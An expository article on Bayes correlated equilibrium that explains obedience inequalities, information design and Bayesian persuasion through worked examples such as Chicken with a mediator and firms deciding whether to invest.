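# Bayes Correlated Equilibrium: How Signals Manage Externalities, and What Changes When Signals Depend on Actions

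## Games, externalities and correlated signals

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do, a Bayes correlated equilibrium describes every way a group could behave when its members are unsure about some fact that matters to them and each has received some information about it, possibly related to what the others have received. For example, drivers may be choosing between two roads when an accident may have closed one of them, or firms may have to invest before they know how good the market will be. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) sets out the concept in general form. The concept combines two older ideas, equilibria in which private messages link the players' choices and games in which the players do not know all the payoffs.

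### Games and Nash equilibrium

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as a set of players, a list of possible actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of actions, with higher numbers for results that are better for that player. A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to everyone else's. Players may also randomise, for example by daring with probability one third, and Nash called such a plan a mixed strategy. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

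Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain the definition partly by imagining an adviser who tells each player what to do. The advice is an equilibrium if no player would do better by ignoring it while everyone else follows it.

An equilibrium can be bad for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 2 if both cooperate and both get 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting is the best response whether the other player cooperates (6 against 2) or defects (1 against 0). So the only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each player 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Holt and Roth trace the game to an experiment at the RAND Corporation in January 1950, and they report that in this and countless later experiments people often managed some cooperation.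 The equilibrium still shows why such cooperation is hard to sustain.

### Externalities

The problem in the prisoner's dilemma is an externality, an effect of one player's action on another player's payoff. Each player considers only their own payoff when choosing an action. Switching to defection against a cooperator raises a player's own payoff by 4 and lowers the other player's by 2. Against a defector, the switch raises the player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 5.

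*Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) gives pollution as the standard case. A factory owner considers wages and materials but not the neighbours' medical bills, so the private cost is lower than the cost to society and the factory produces too much. Externalities can also be positive, as when one firm's research adds to knowledge that other firms use. The example used below is traffic, where a driver who joins a busy road considers their own delay but not the few seconds their car adds for everyone behind.

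Economists have two usual remedies for externalities. Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm done to others, so that the person causing it has a reason to consider it. Ronald Coase pointed to bargaining between the parties, which Helbling notes works only where property rights are clear, bargaining costs little and no party lacks information. Both remedies involve payments or enforceable rights. Giving players information can change what they do without either, even though they remain as selfish as before.

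### Chicken with a mediator

Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or yield (swerve). If both dare, they crash and get 0 each. If one dares and the other yields, the daring driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both yield, each gets 6.

A driver's best response is to yield if the other dares, since 2 beats 0, and to dare if the other yields, since 7 beats 6. That gives two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other yields. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver dares with probability 1/3. If the other driver dares with probability *p*, daring earns 7(1 − *p*) and yielding earns 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 1/3, so neither driver can gain by changing. Each expects 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

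If one driver yields, the other gains 1 by daring instead of yielding, and the externality is the 4 that the yielding driver loses. The drivers' payoffs total 12 when both yield and 9 when only one dares, but if both were yielding, each would be tempted to dare for the extra 1.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses these payoffs to show what correlated advice can do. A mediator has three cards, marked (dare, yield), (yield, dare) and (yield, yield), and draws one, each with probability 1/3. The mediator then privately tells each driver only that driver's own part of the card. Both drivers know how the draw works.

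A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield", and obeys, since daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the card is one of two equally likely ones, so the other driver will dare or yield with probability 1/2 each. Yielding then earns ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4 and daring earns ½ × 0 + ½ × 7 = 3.5, so the driver obeys here too. When both obey, each expects (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

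| Outcome | Payoffs | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Aumann's three cards | Best card mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | 0, 0 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dare, yield | 7, 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Yield, dare | 2, 7 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Yield, yield | 6, 6 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Expected payoff per driver | | 4.67 | 5 | 5.25 |

The two drivers yield at the same time less often with the three cards than in the mixed equilibrium. They gain because they never crash, which they cannot guarantee when they randomise separately.

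The advice must also be private. If the mediator read the card aloud, two drivers who heard "both yield" would each dare, knowing that the other meant to yield. With public announcements, the drivers can only switch among the Nash equilibria, where their combined payoff averages between 9 and 9⅓. Private advice raises it to 10, because a driver told to yield cannot rule out that the other will dare, and so follows the advice.

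The mediator can raise the probability of the (yield, yield) card to one half and still have both drivers obey. Let that probability be *q*, and let the other two cards share the rest equally. Compared with daring, a driver who obeys "yield" gains 2 if the other dares, which has probability (1 − *q*)/2, and loses 1 if the other yields, which has probability *q*. Obeying is therefore optimal as long as 1 − *q* is at least *q*, so *q* can be at most one half. At that point each driver expects 5.25. No obedient scheme gives the two a higher combined payoff, though each would get 6 if both always yielded.

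Aumann called a plan of this kind a correlated equilibrium. For two players, write *p*(*j*, *k*) for the probability that the mediator recommends action *j* to player 1 and *k* to player 2, and *u*₁ for player 1's payoff. Player 1 has no reason to replace a recommended action *j* with another action *m* when

Σₖ [*u*₁(*j*, *k*) − *u*₁(*m*, *k*)] *p*(*j*, *k*) ≥ 0,

and player 2 has a matching condition. These inequalities are linear in the probabilities, so anyone can find the best plan for a given purpose by linear programming, a routine computation.

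The idea is older than the 1987 paper. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review that shares the title of Aumann's 1974 article, *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, describe the example he used there, a larger game that contains the Chicken payoffs. A device picks A, B or C at random. One player learns only whether it picked A, and the other learns only whether it picked C. These signals let each player get 5, more than either gets in any Nash equilibrium of the game. The 1974 article has no mediator, and Rosenthal coined the name "correlated equilibrium" in the same year.

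The 1987 paper added a reason to expect such behaviour. Aumann doubted that players would follow a Nash equilibrium just because it was one. Each should play a part only if the others will play theirs, which he thought "will sound like a plain old circular argument" to many readers. He proved that if all players start from the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given what that player knows, their actions must form a correlated equilibrium. The private information can come from any source, and a mediator is one way to picture it.

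Correlation does not always help. Aumann noted that in the prisoner's dilemma, a coin toss that picked one player to defect and the other to cooperate would give each an average of 3 if both obeyed. But the player picked to cooperate would defect anyway, since defecting is better whatever the other does. Forges and Ray list other cases where correlated equilibria offer nothing beyond Nash equilibria. In zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two players cannot both come out ahead. Liu proved in 1996 that when firms with constant unit costs compete by choosing how much to produce, and demand is linear, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. Private advice can therefore reduce an externality only where obeying it is in each player's interest, as it is in Chicken because players fear a crash.

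### When the payoffs are uncertain

The two drivers in Chicken know exactly what each outcome is worth. But drivers on real roads do not know whether there has been an accident, and firms do not know each other's costs. A payoff state is an unknown fact like these that affects payoffs and that no player controls.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explained why theorists had made little progress on such games. If two firms do not know each other's costs, each must guess the other's costs, then guess what the other guesses about its own, and so on. He replaced this endless series of guesses with a lottery. Before play starts, chance draws the uncertain facts from a probability distribution that every player knows, called the common prior, and each player then learns part of the result.

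Aumann regarded the common prior as the one assumption in his model that did not follow from treating players as rational users of probability. He defended it by arguing that people's probabilities should differ only because they have had different information. Without this assumption, the theory would rule out very little. In one of his zero-sum games, for example, both players can expect to win 3 if they may disagree about the odds.

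A signal is whatever a player observes before acting. The player uses it to update the prior by Bayes's rule, so the probability of a state given the signal is the probability that the state and signal occur together, divided by the total probability of the signal. In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, each player's action after every possible signal is a best response to the other players' strategies, given the player's updated beliefs.

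*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) describes an investment problem in which the market is good or bad with equal probability. Investing earns 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, and staying out earns 0. Suppose there are two firms, and each firm's payoff falls by 0.1 when both invest. Each firm receives a private signal, "good" or "bad", that matches the true state with probability 0.7. The signals are independent given the state.

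A firm that sees "good" calculates the probability of a good market as (0.5 × 0.7)/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7. Investing alone would then earn 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.085 on average. The other firm has also seen "good" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the other firm invests whenever it sees "good", the expected loss from crowding is 0.058. Investing still earns 0.027 on average, more than the zero from staying out, so the firm invests. After "bad", investing loses more than half a unit on average, so the firm stays out. It is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium for both firms to invest on "good" and stay out on "bad".

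It also illustrates the externality. A firm that invests when its signal is "good" raises its own expected payoff by 0.027 and lowers its rival's by 0.058, so the two would earn more in total if one of them never invested.

### The basic game and the information structure

Only some of the numbers in this example concern what the firms know. Bergemann and Morris divide any such game in two. The basic game contains the players, their actions, their payoffs, the payoff states and the common prior. The information structure is the rule that gives the probability of each combination of signals in each state. The same basic game can go with any number of information structures, and behaviour changes with them:

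| Signals | Chance each firm invests, good market | Chance each firm invests, bad market | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private, 70% accurate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0135 |
| Fully accurate | 1 | 0 | 0.225 |

The correlation between signals matters as well as their accuracy. Suppose both firms see the same 70% accurate signal instead of separate ones. Each knows exactly as much about the market as before, but a firm that sees "good" now knows that its rival has seen it too. If the rival is sure to invest, investing earns 0.085 − 0.1 = −0.015, so it is better to stay out. The firms can settle on an equilibrium in which just one of them invests after "good". Their combined expected payoff then rises from 0.027 to 0.0425 without a tax.

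Someone may choose that link on purpose. Bergemann and Morris call this person an information designer, who commits in advance to a rule for sending signals but cannot pay the players or control their actions. A road authority that decides what to tell each driver about an accident comes close to this. The designer can also be hypothetical, used to work out what could happen under every possible information structure. In both cases, the players still ignore the costs they impose on one another, and the question is how much signals alone can reduce those costs.

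## What a Bayes correlated equilibrium is

A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a plan of behaviour for a group such that no member expects to gain by departing from it. The plan can depend on facts that nobody in the group knows. Bergemann and Morris define it for a basic game together with an information structure.

In the basic game, player *i* chooses an action *a*ᵢ from a finite set, and *a* is the list of everyone's actions. The payoff state *θ* has probability *ψ*(*θ*) under the common prior. Player *i*'s payoff, *u*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*), depends on everyone's actions and the state.

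The information structure describes what the players know before a designer tells them anything. Player *i* sees a signal *t*ᵢ, which Bergemann and Morris call the player's type, and the players' signals *t* have joint probability *π*(*t* | *θ*) in state *θ*. If the players know nothing beyond the prior, the signals drop out of the formulas.

A decision rule *σ* gives the probability *σ*(*a* | *t*, *θ*) of each action profile *a*, for every state *θ* and signal profile *t*. For example, suppose two drivers can use a main road that an accident may have narrowed. One decision rule sends both down the main road if it is clear, and otherwise picks one of them at random to take the side road. This rule depends on whether there was an accident, even if neither driver knows.

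### The order of events

Bergemann and Morris describe the designer and the players as moving in a fixed order:

1. The designer commits to a decision rule.
2. Chance draws the payoff state.
3. Each player sees a private signal.
4. Each player receives a private recommendation, which the rule generates from the state and the signals.
5. The players act, all at the same time.
6. The players receive their payoffs.

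The designer commits before the state is drawn. In models of cheap talk and signalling, an informed party sees the state and then decides what to say. In that position, a government that wanted firms to invest would recommend investing in good and bad times alike, and firms would ignore it. If it commits in advance to recommend staying out in some of the bad cases, firms can learn something about the state from a recommendation to invest.

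The designer does not need to know the state, as long as the recommendations can depend on it. Bergemann and Morris compare this to a doctor who orders a diagnostic test. The doctor chooses how closely the result will follow the patient's condition without knowing the condition.

A designer could also send other kinds of message, such as a forecast or a map. But any message leads its receiver to some action, so the designer might as well recommend that action instead. Economists call this replacement the revelation principle. It is also the main step in proving that Bayes correlated equilibrium covers every possible information structure.

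### The obedience inequality

Suppose player *i* has seen the signal *t*ᵢ and receives the recommendation *a*ᵢ. Write *a*₋ᵢ and *t*₋ᵢ for the other players' actions and signals. The player has no reason to switch to another action *a*ᵢ′ if

Σ [*u*ᵢ((*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*) − *u*ᵢ((*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*)] *σ*((*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) | (*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ), *θ*) *π*((*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) | *θ*) *ψ*(*θ*) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything player *i* does not know, namely *a*₋ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ and *θ*.

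The term in square brackets is what the player gains by taking *a*ᵢ instead of *a*ᵢ′ for one combination of state, signals and recommended actions. The three factors after it multiply to the probability of that combination. The state is *θ* with probability *ψ*(*θ*), the players see those signals with probability *π*, and the rule then recommends those actions with probability *σ*. The player may lose by obeying in some cases, provided the gains in the others make up for it.

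There is one such inequality for each combination of player, signal, recommended action and alternative action. A decision rule that satisfies all of them is obedient, and Bergemann and Morris call such a rule a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

The players themselves would reason a little differently, because by the time they choose they have already seen something. By Bayes's rule, player *i* now gives the case (*a*₋ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ, *θ*) the probability

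*σ*((*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) | (*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ), *θ*) *π*((*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) | *θ*) *ψ*(*θ*) / *D*,

where *D* is the total probability that player *i* sees *t*ᵢ and receives *a*ᵢ. To find *D*, add up the numerator over all the others' actions, all their signals and all the states. The player then compares the expected payoff from *a*ᵢ with the expected payoff from *a*ᵢ′, using these probabilities for both. They are the same for both because the recommendations went out before anyone acted.

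*D* depends only on *t*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ, so it is the same in every term on both sides. Multiplying through by *D* gives back the inequality above. If *D* is zero, the player never receives that recommendation after that signal, and the inequality holds trivially.

With *D* in place, *σ* appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Without *D*, *σ* appears once in each term, multiplied by numbers the game fixes in advance, so the inequalities are linear. The average of two obedient rules is therefore also obedient. If the designer's own payoff from each action profile and state is a known number, its expected value is also linear in *σ*, and the designer's best rule solves a linear program, as in Aumann's case. For two firms with two actions and two possible signals each, the program has eight obedience inequalities.

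### One firm deciding whether to invest

The smallest interesting example is the investment problem with one firm that has no signal of its own. As before, good and bad markets are equally likely. Investing earns 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, while staying out earns 0. Without further information, the firm stays out, because investing would earn ½ × 0.55 − ½ × 1 = −0.225 on average.

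A decision rule for this firm consists of two numbers. Let *G* be the probability that the firm receives the recommendation to invest when the market is good, and *B* the same probability when it is bad. The firm obeys that recommendation if

½ × 0.55 × *G* − ½ × *B* ≥ 0, or *B* ≤ 0.55*G*.

It obeys the recommendation to stay out if investing would not pay, so

½ × 0.55 × (1 − *G*) − ½ × (1 − *B*) ≤ 0, or *B* ≤ 0.45 + 0.55*G*.

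Any rule that satisfies the inequality for investing also satisfies the one for staying out, so only the former matters.

Now suppose the designer is a government that wants the firm to invest as often as possible, whatever the market. It can set *G* to 1, and then *B* can be as high as 0.55. So the firm always invests in a good market and invests 55% of the time in a bad one. The four possible cases have these probabilities:

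| | Bad market | Good market |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| Stay out | 0.225 | 0 |

The firm invests 77.5% of the time, compared with never if it had no information and half the time if it had full information. The government gets the extra investment by recommending "invest" in some bad markets as well as in all the good ones. When the firm hears "invest", the market is good with probability 0.5/0.775, or about 0.645. At that probability investing breaks even (0.645 × 0.55 − 0.355 × 1 = 0), so the firm is willing to invest. When it hears "stay out", it knows that the market is bad.

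A firm that is exactly indifferent might refuse to invest. The government can prevent this with very little loss by lowering *B* to, say, 0.54, so that the firm strictly prefers to invest whenever the government recommends it.

The firm's expected payoff is 0 with the government's advice, the same as with no information. Full information would raise it to 0.275.

The government's rule is one of many obedient rules. If we plot *B* along the bottom of a square and *G* up the side, the obedient rules fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0.55, 1), which covers 27.5% of the square. The corners are the outcomes with no information, full information and the government's mixture, respectively, and every other obedient rule is a weighted average of the three. For instance, following a signal that is right 70% of the time gives *G* = 0.7 and *B* = 0.3, which lies inside the triangle.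 Always investing, at (1, 1), lies outside it and so is not obedient.

The triangle does not depend on what the designer wants. Bergemann and Morris therefore first find all the obedient rules and then pick the one that suits the designer best. A government that cared only about the firm's profit would choose the corner (0, 1) and reveal everything.

### One state, or one player

With a single payoff state, players have nothing to learn about the payoffs, so the state and the signals drop out of the obedience inequality and the sum runs over the others' actions alone. The inequality becomes Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium, so the card draws in Chicken are also Bayes correlated equilibria.

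When there are several states, the designer can know more than all the players combined. Earlier versions of correlated equilibrium for games with uncertain payoffs did not allow this. Forges compared five of them in 1993, and in the most permissive one the mediator can use everything the players know between them, but nothing more. The firm in the example knows nothing, so under that definition the recommendation could not vary with the market. *G* and *B* would have to be equal, and the only obedient rule would be never to invest.

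In *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, Bergemann and Morris (2013) concede that a mediator who knows the state "seems contrived" to someone inventing a concept from scratch. They defend the assumption because it gives exactly the set of outcomes that can arise under some information structure. The firm, for example, might have read a market report that the analyst has never seen.

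With a single player, economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion, after Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, so without evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time.

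The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and points to guilt 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. The evidence then points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the defendant is guilty in half of those cases. That is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of the time despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

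The investment example is the same problem with different labels. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that Bayes's rule requires only that the receiver's beliefs average out to the prior. The firm's belief is 0.645 with probability 0.775 and 0 with probability 0.225, which averages to the prior of 0.5.

With only one player, there is no externality to manage, and a designer who shares the player's aims has no reason to hide anything. With several players, the designer can also choose how to correlate their recommendations, and hiding information can make the players better off as a group.

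### When the firm has its own signal

Suppose the firm has done market research whose result, "good" or "bad", is correct with probability *q*, and that the designer can see the result. Bergemann and Morris think this assumption is natural when the information comes from newspapers and public reports, which a regulator cannot suppress but can take into account.

If *q* is below 1/1.55, or about 0.645, investing would lose money even after a "good" research result. The firm therefore still stays out unless it gets more information, and the designer can bring about exactly the same behaviour as before.

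If *q* is higher, the firm will invest after "good" unless the designer talks it out of it. Let *G*₁ and *B*₁ be the probabilities of a recommendation to invest after "good", in the good and the bad market, and *G*₂ and *B*₂ the same after "bad". A firm with a "good" result obeys the recommendation to stay out if

0.55*q*(1 − *G*₁) ≤ (1 − *q*)(1 − *B*₁),

and a firm with a "bad" result obeys the recommendation to invest if

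*qB*₂ ≤ 0.55(1 − *q*)*G*₂.

The overall probability of investing is *G* = *qG*₁ + (1 − *q*)*G*₂ in a good market and *B* = (1 − *q*)*B*₁ + *qB*₂ in a bad one. Adding the two inequalities gives

*B* ≤ 0.55*G* − (1.55*q* − 1).

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, derive the same boundary for a depositor deciding whether to leave money in a bank that may be insolvent. Their designer is a regulator who runs stress tests and wants to prevent a run.

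The inequality requires the firm's expected payoff, ½(0.55*G* − *B*), to be at least ½(1.55*q* − 1), which is what it would earn by acting on its own research. The designer can therefore bring about any *G* and *B* that leave the firm no worse off than if it had ignored the designer.

| Accuracy of the firm's signal | Most investment in a bad market (with *G* = 1) | Least investment in a good market (with *B* = 0) | Firm's lowest expected payoff |
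|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.465 | 0.155 | 0.0425 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.436 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.155 | 0.718 | 0.1975 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.275 |

The more the firm knows, the less the designer can influence its decision. A firm with perfect research invests in good markets and stays out of bad ones, whatever the designer recommends.

The designer can also achieve less if it cannot see the firm's research result. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and the designer has to ask for the result, but still wants the firm to invest in every good market. The firm would then report whichever result led to less investment in bad markets. So *B*₁ and *B*₂ must be equal, and a firm with a "bad" result will obey only if both are at most 0.55 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.236. A designer who can see the result can raise the overall probability of investment in a bad market to 0.465. The definition of a Bayes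 correlated equilibrium assumes that the designer can see it.

The definition also assumes that players judge each recommendation after receiving it. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026), which studies the lowest revenue a seller can expect when the buyers' information is unknown, also considers a weaker condition, under which a buyer decides in advance whether to follow every recommendation or always make the same bid. A firm choosing this way would accept any rule in the original triangle, however good its research, because it could no longer act on what the research found. If buyers learn by comparing their earnings with what a fixed bid would have earned, only the weaker condition is guaranteed to hold eventually.

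### A real designer or an analyst's device

Bergemann and Morris distinguish a literal and a metaphorical reading of this setup. In the literal reading, someone actually chooses the information, as a regulator does with stress tests or a navigation app does with routes. Whoever chooses it must be able to commit. In the lecture slides *Static Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) call this assumption "iffy" in many applications.

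A sender can do without some of the commitment, at least when there is one sender and one receiver. Kamenica (2019) describes a version in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out, then privately decides which verifiable results to reveal. The outcomes are the same as with full commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Stewart 2025) goes further, with a sender who gathers evidence in private and a receiver who does not know how many experiments the sender could have run. Under general conditions, the sender still does as well as one who can commit.

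A real designer with several players also faces the problem that the same recommendations may have more than one equilibrium. Obedience guarantees that following them is an equilibrium, but the players may settle on a different one. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example. Each of two players has a target action, and the designer wants both to choose their targets. One player is picked at random to be the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader gets 0 for choosing their target and −1 for missing it, whatever the follower does. The follower does best to choose their target if the leader does and to miss it if the leader misses.

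If the designer tells the players only what to do, neither knows who is leading. When both miss their targets, each gets −1 as leader or 1 as follower, an average of 0. A player who chose the target while the other missed would get 0 as leader and −2 as follower, an average of −1. So both players disobeying is an equilibrium. If the designer also tells them their roles, the leader always chooses the target and the follower does the same, which is then the only equilibrium.

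Whitmeyer proves that, in games with uncertain payoffs, recommending actions to the players is always enough only if the designer assumes they will choose her preferred equilibrium. If she has to plan for a worse one, she may need to tell them more than what to do.

This is less of a problem in the metaphorical reading, where the designer is only a device the analyst uses to list possible outcomes. An outcome belongs on the list if it is an equilibrium under at least one information structure.

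Bergemann and Morris's own applications are mostly of this kind. In one of them, with Benjamin Brooks, the only player is a monopolist who does not know how much each customer would pay. Suppose a third of the customers value the product at 1, a third at 2 and a third at 3, and the product costs nothing to make. A seller who knows only these proportions charges 2 and earns 4/3 per customer, while buyers gain 1/3 on average. A seller who knows each customer's value charges each customer that amount, earns 2 per customer on average and leaves the buyers no gain.

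Other information can lead to quite different results. Suppose the seller can sort the customers into three groups:

| Share of customers | Values within the group | Prices that earn the seller the most |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 (half), 2 (a sixth), 3 (a third) | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | 2 (a third), 3 (two thirds) | 2 or 3 |
| 1/6 | 2 (all) | 2 |

The seller earns 4/3 whichever of these prices it picks. If it charges the lowest one in each group, everybody buys and the buyers gain 2/3. If it charges the highest, the buyers gain nothing. Both outcomes are Bayes correlated equilibria. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris showed that any division is possible in which the seller earns at least 4/3, the buyers do not lose and the two sides together get at most 2. An analyst who does not know what the seller knows cannot narrow the possibilities further.

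Economists also use the concept to interpret data. *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) considers whether any information structure could explain people's behaviour when an analyst knows the prior and how often they take each action, but not what information they have. For the firm without research, the highest possible frequency of investment is 77.5%. If many such firms invested 80% of the time, the analyst could conclude that the assumed payoffs or prior were wrong, or that the firms were not maximising their profits.

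The analyst can also account for information the players are known to have. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) does this by assuming that players have at least a baseline level of information and leaving any further information unspecified. In the investment example, an analyst who knew that every firm had a signal that was right at least 70% of the time could rule out any frequency above 73.25%.

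Bergemann, Brooks and Morris use the same inequalities to predict what people would do if payoffs changed but their information did not. They combine the observed choice and the hypothetical one into a single larger problem and look for all the obedient rules that fit the data. The prediction is usually a range, because different information could produce the same observed behaviour.

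## Why it covers every possible information structure

Bergemann and Morris proved in 2016 that, whatever the information structure, some obedient rule describes how the players behave. This matters to anyone who uses Bayes correlated equilibrium to predict behaviour or interpret data, because the predicted range would be too narrow if obedient rules left out some possible behaviour.

The theorem starts from a basic game and a given information structure, which specifies the minimum each player knows. The players may also see extra signals of any kind. A decision rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if and only if it describes how the players behave in a Bayes Nash equilibrium of the game with some set of extra signals.

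*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) defines "extra" precisely. Each player keeps the original signal *t*ᵢ and also sees a new one, *m*ᵢ. The new signals have joint probability *φ*(*m* | *t*, *θ*), so they can depend on the state, on everyone's original signals and on one another. If the players start with no signals, every information structure fits this description.

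### The proof

An obedient decision rule *σ* arises in equilibrium when its recommendations are used as the signals. Player *i* sees *t*ᵢ and a recommended action *a*ᵢ, and each profile of recommendations *a* has probability *σ*(*a* | *t*, *θ*). If all the other players follow their recommendations, the obedience inequality guarantees that *a*ᵢ is a best response for player *i*. Following the recommendations is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium, and the players' resulting behaviour is *σ*.

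For the converse, suppose that the players see arbitrary extra signals and play some Bayes Nash equilibrium. Let *b*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ | *t*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ) be the probability that player *i* takes *a*ᵢ after seeing *t*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ, and let *b*₋ᵢ be the probability that the other players take *a*₋ᵢ after seeing their signals. Their behaviour amounts to the decision rule

*σ*(*a* | *t*, *θ*) = Σ *φ*(*m* | *t*, *θ*) *b*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ | *t*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ) *b*₋ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ | *t*₋ᵢ, *m*₋ᵢ),

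where the sum runs over *m*. It remains to show that this rule is obedient. Player *i* takes *a*ᵢ after seeing *t*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ only if no other action *a*ᵢ′ would earn more, so

Σ [*u*ᵢ((*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*) − *u*ᵢ((*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*)] *b*₋ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ | *t*₋ᵢ, *m*₋ᵢ) *φ*(*m* | *t*, *θ*) *π*(*t* | *θ*) *ψ*(*θ*) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over *a*₋ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ, *m*₋ᵢ and *θ*. Multiply this by *b*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ | *t*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ). If the player never takes *a*ᵢ after *m*ᵢ, the left side becomes zero and the inequality still holds. Then add up the inequalities for all values of *m*ᵢ. The *b* and *φ* terms now sum to *σ*, which leaves the obedience inequality.

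In effect, this step renames each signal after the action that follows it. Suppose the single firm from the investment example reads a market report before deciding. In the table, the gain from investing already accounts for how often the firm sees each signal.

| What the firm sees | Probability in a good market | Probability in a bad market | Gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
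| "Fair" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| "Poor" | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.295 |
| "Excellent" or "fair", renamed "invest" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

The firm invests after "excellent" and after "fair". If it hears only "invest", it knows less, but its expected gain from investing is a weighted average of the gains after those two signals. Both gains are positive, so it still invests.

Renaming "good" as "invest" and "bad" as "stay out" also works for the two firms with separate 70% accurate signals, who each lose 0.1 if both invest. Both firms then hear "invest" 49% of the time in a good market and 9% of the time in a bad one, and a given firm hears it alone 21% of the time in either market. The gain from obeying is ½(0.49 × 0.45 + 0.21 × 0.55) − ½(0.09 × 1.1 + 0.21 × 1) = 0.0135, the same as each firm's equilibrium payoff.

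The theorem is useful because nobody could check every information structure one by one. In an auction, for example, an economist may see the bids without knowing what the bidders knew about the object or each other. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) uses the theorem to replace all possible signals with one list of inequalities.

### More information, fewer outcomes

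The designer can influence a firm less when the firm has better research of its own. Extending this to games with several players requires a way to rank the players' information.

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell ranked signals for a single player. One signal is at least as informative as another if adding noise to it produces the other. For instance, a 70% accurate signal is a 90% accurate one reversed at random a quarter of the time (0.9 × ¾ + 0.1 × ¼ = 0.7). Bergemann and Morris point out that the more informative signal also gives the smaller set of Bayes correlated equilibria in every decision problem.

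With several players, what each can infer about the others' signals matters too. Signals from two information structures, *S* and *S*′, can be drawn jointly, and the draws may be correlated as long as each structure keeps its own probabilities. *S* is individually sufficient for *S*′ if, in some such joint draw, a player who knows their *S* signal learns nothing more from their *S*′ signal about the state or the others' *S* signals.

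Every outcome that is possible when players start with *S* is then also possible when they start with *S*′. A designer whose players have *S*′ signals can imitate any obedient rule for players with *S* signals by drawing the *S* signals that would go with the *S*′ signals, then recommending what the rule prescribes. A player who knew both of their signals would obey, since the *S*′ signal adds nothing to the *S* signal. Because this is true for every *S* signal, a player who knows only the *S*′ signal also obeys.

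Conversely, if *S* is not individually sufficient for *S*′, some game has an outcome that is possible under *S* but not under *S*′.

Individual sufficiency depends on what each player learns separately, not on what the players could learn by combining their signals. Suppose two players each privately see a fair coin. The coins always match in one state and always differ in the other. Neither player learns anything about the state from their own coin, although together they could work it out. Having no signals is therefore individually sufficient for having the coins, and the coins do not shrink the set of outcomes. The coins are not individually sufficient for an information structure that tells one player the state, even though the two coins together reveal it.

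In games, more information can make players better or worse off. It lets them vary their behaviour with what they know, but it also adds obedience constraints, since better-informed players must still be willing to follow the plan. In Bayes correlated equilibrium, giving players more information has only the second effect, because the designer can already supply any information they lack.

An analyst can use this shrinkage to test what people know, as *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* does. For instance, if firms in the one-firm investment problem invested 75% of the time, the analyst could reject the hypothesis that every firm had research that was right at least 70% of the time, because such research would cap investment at 73.25%.

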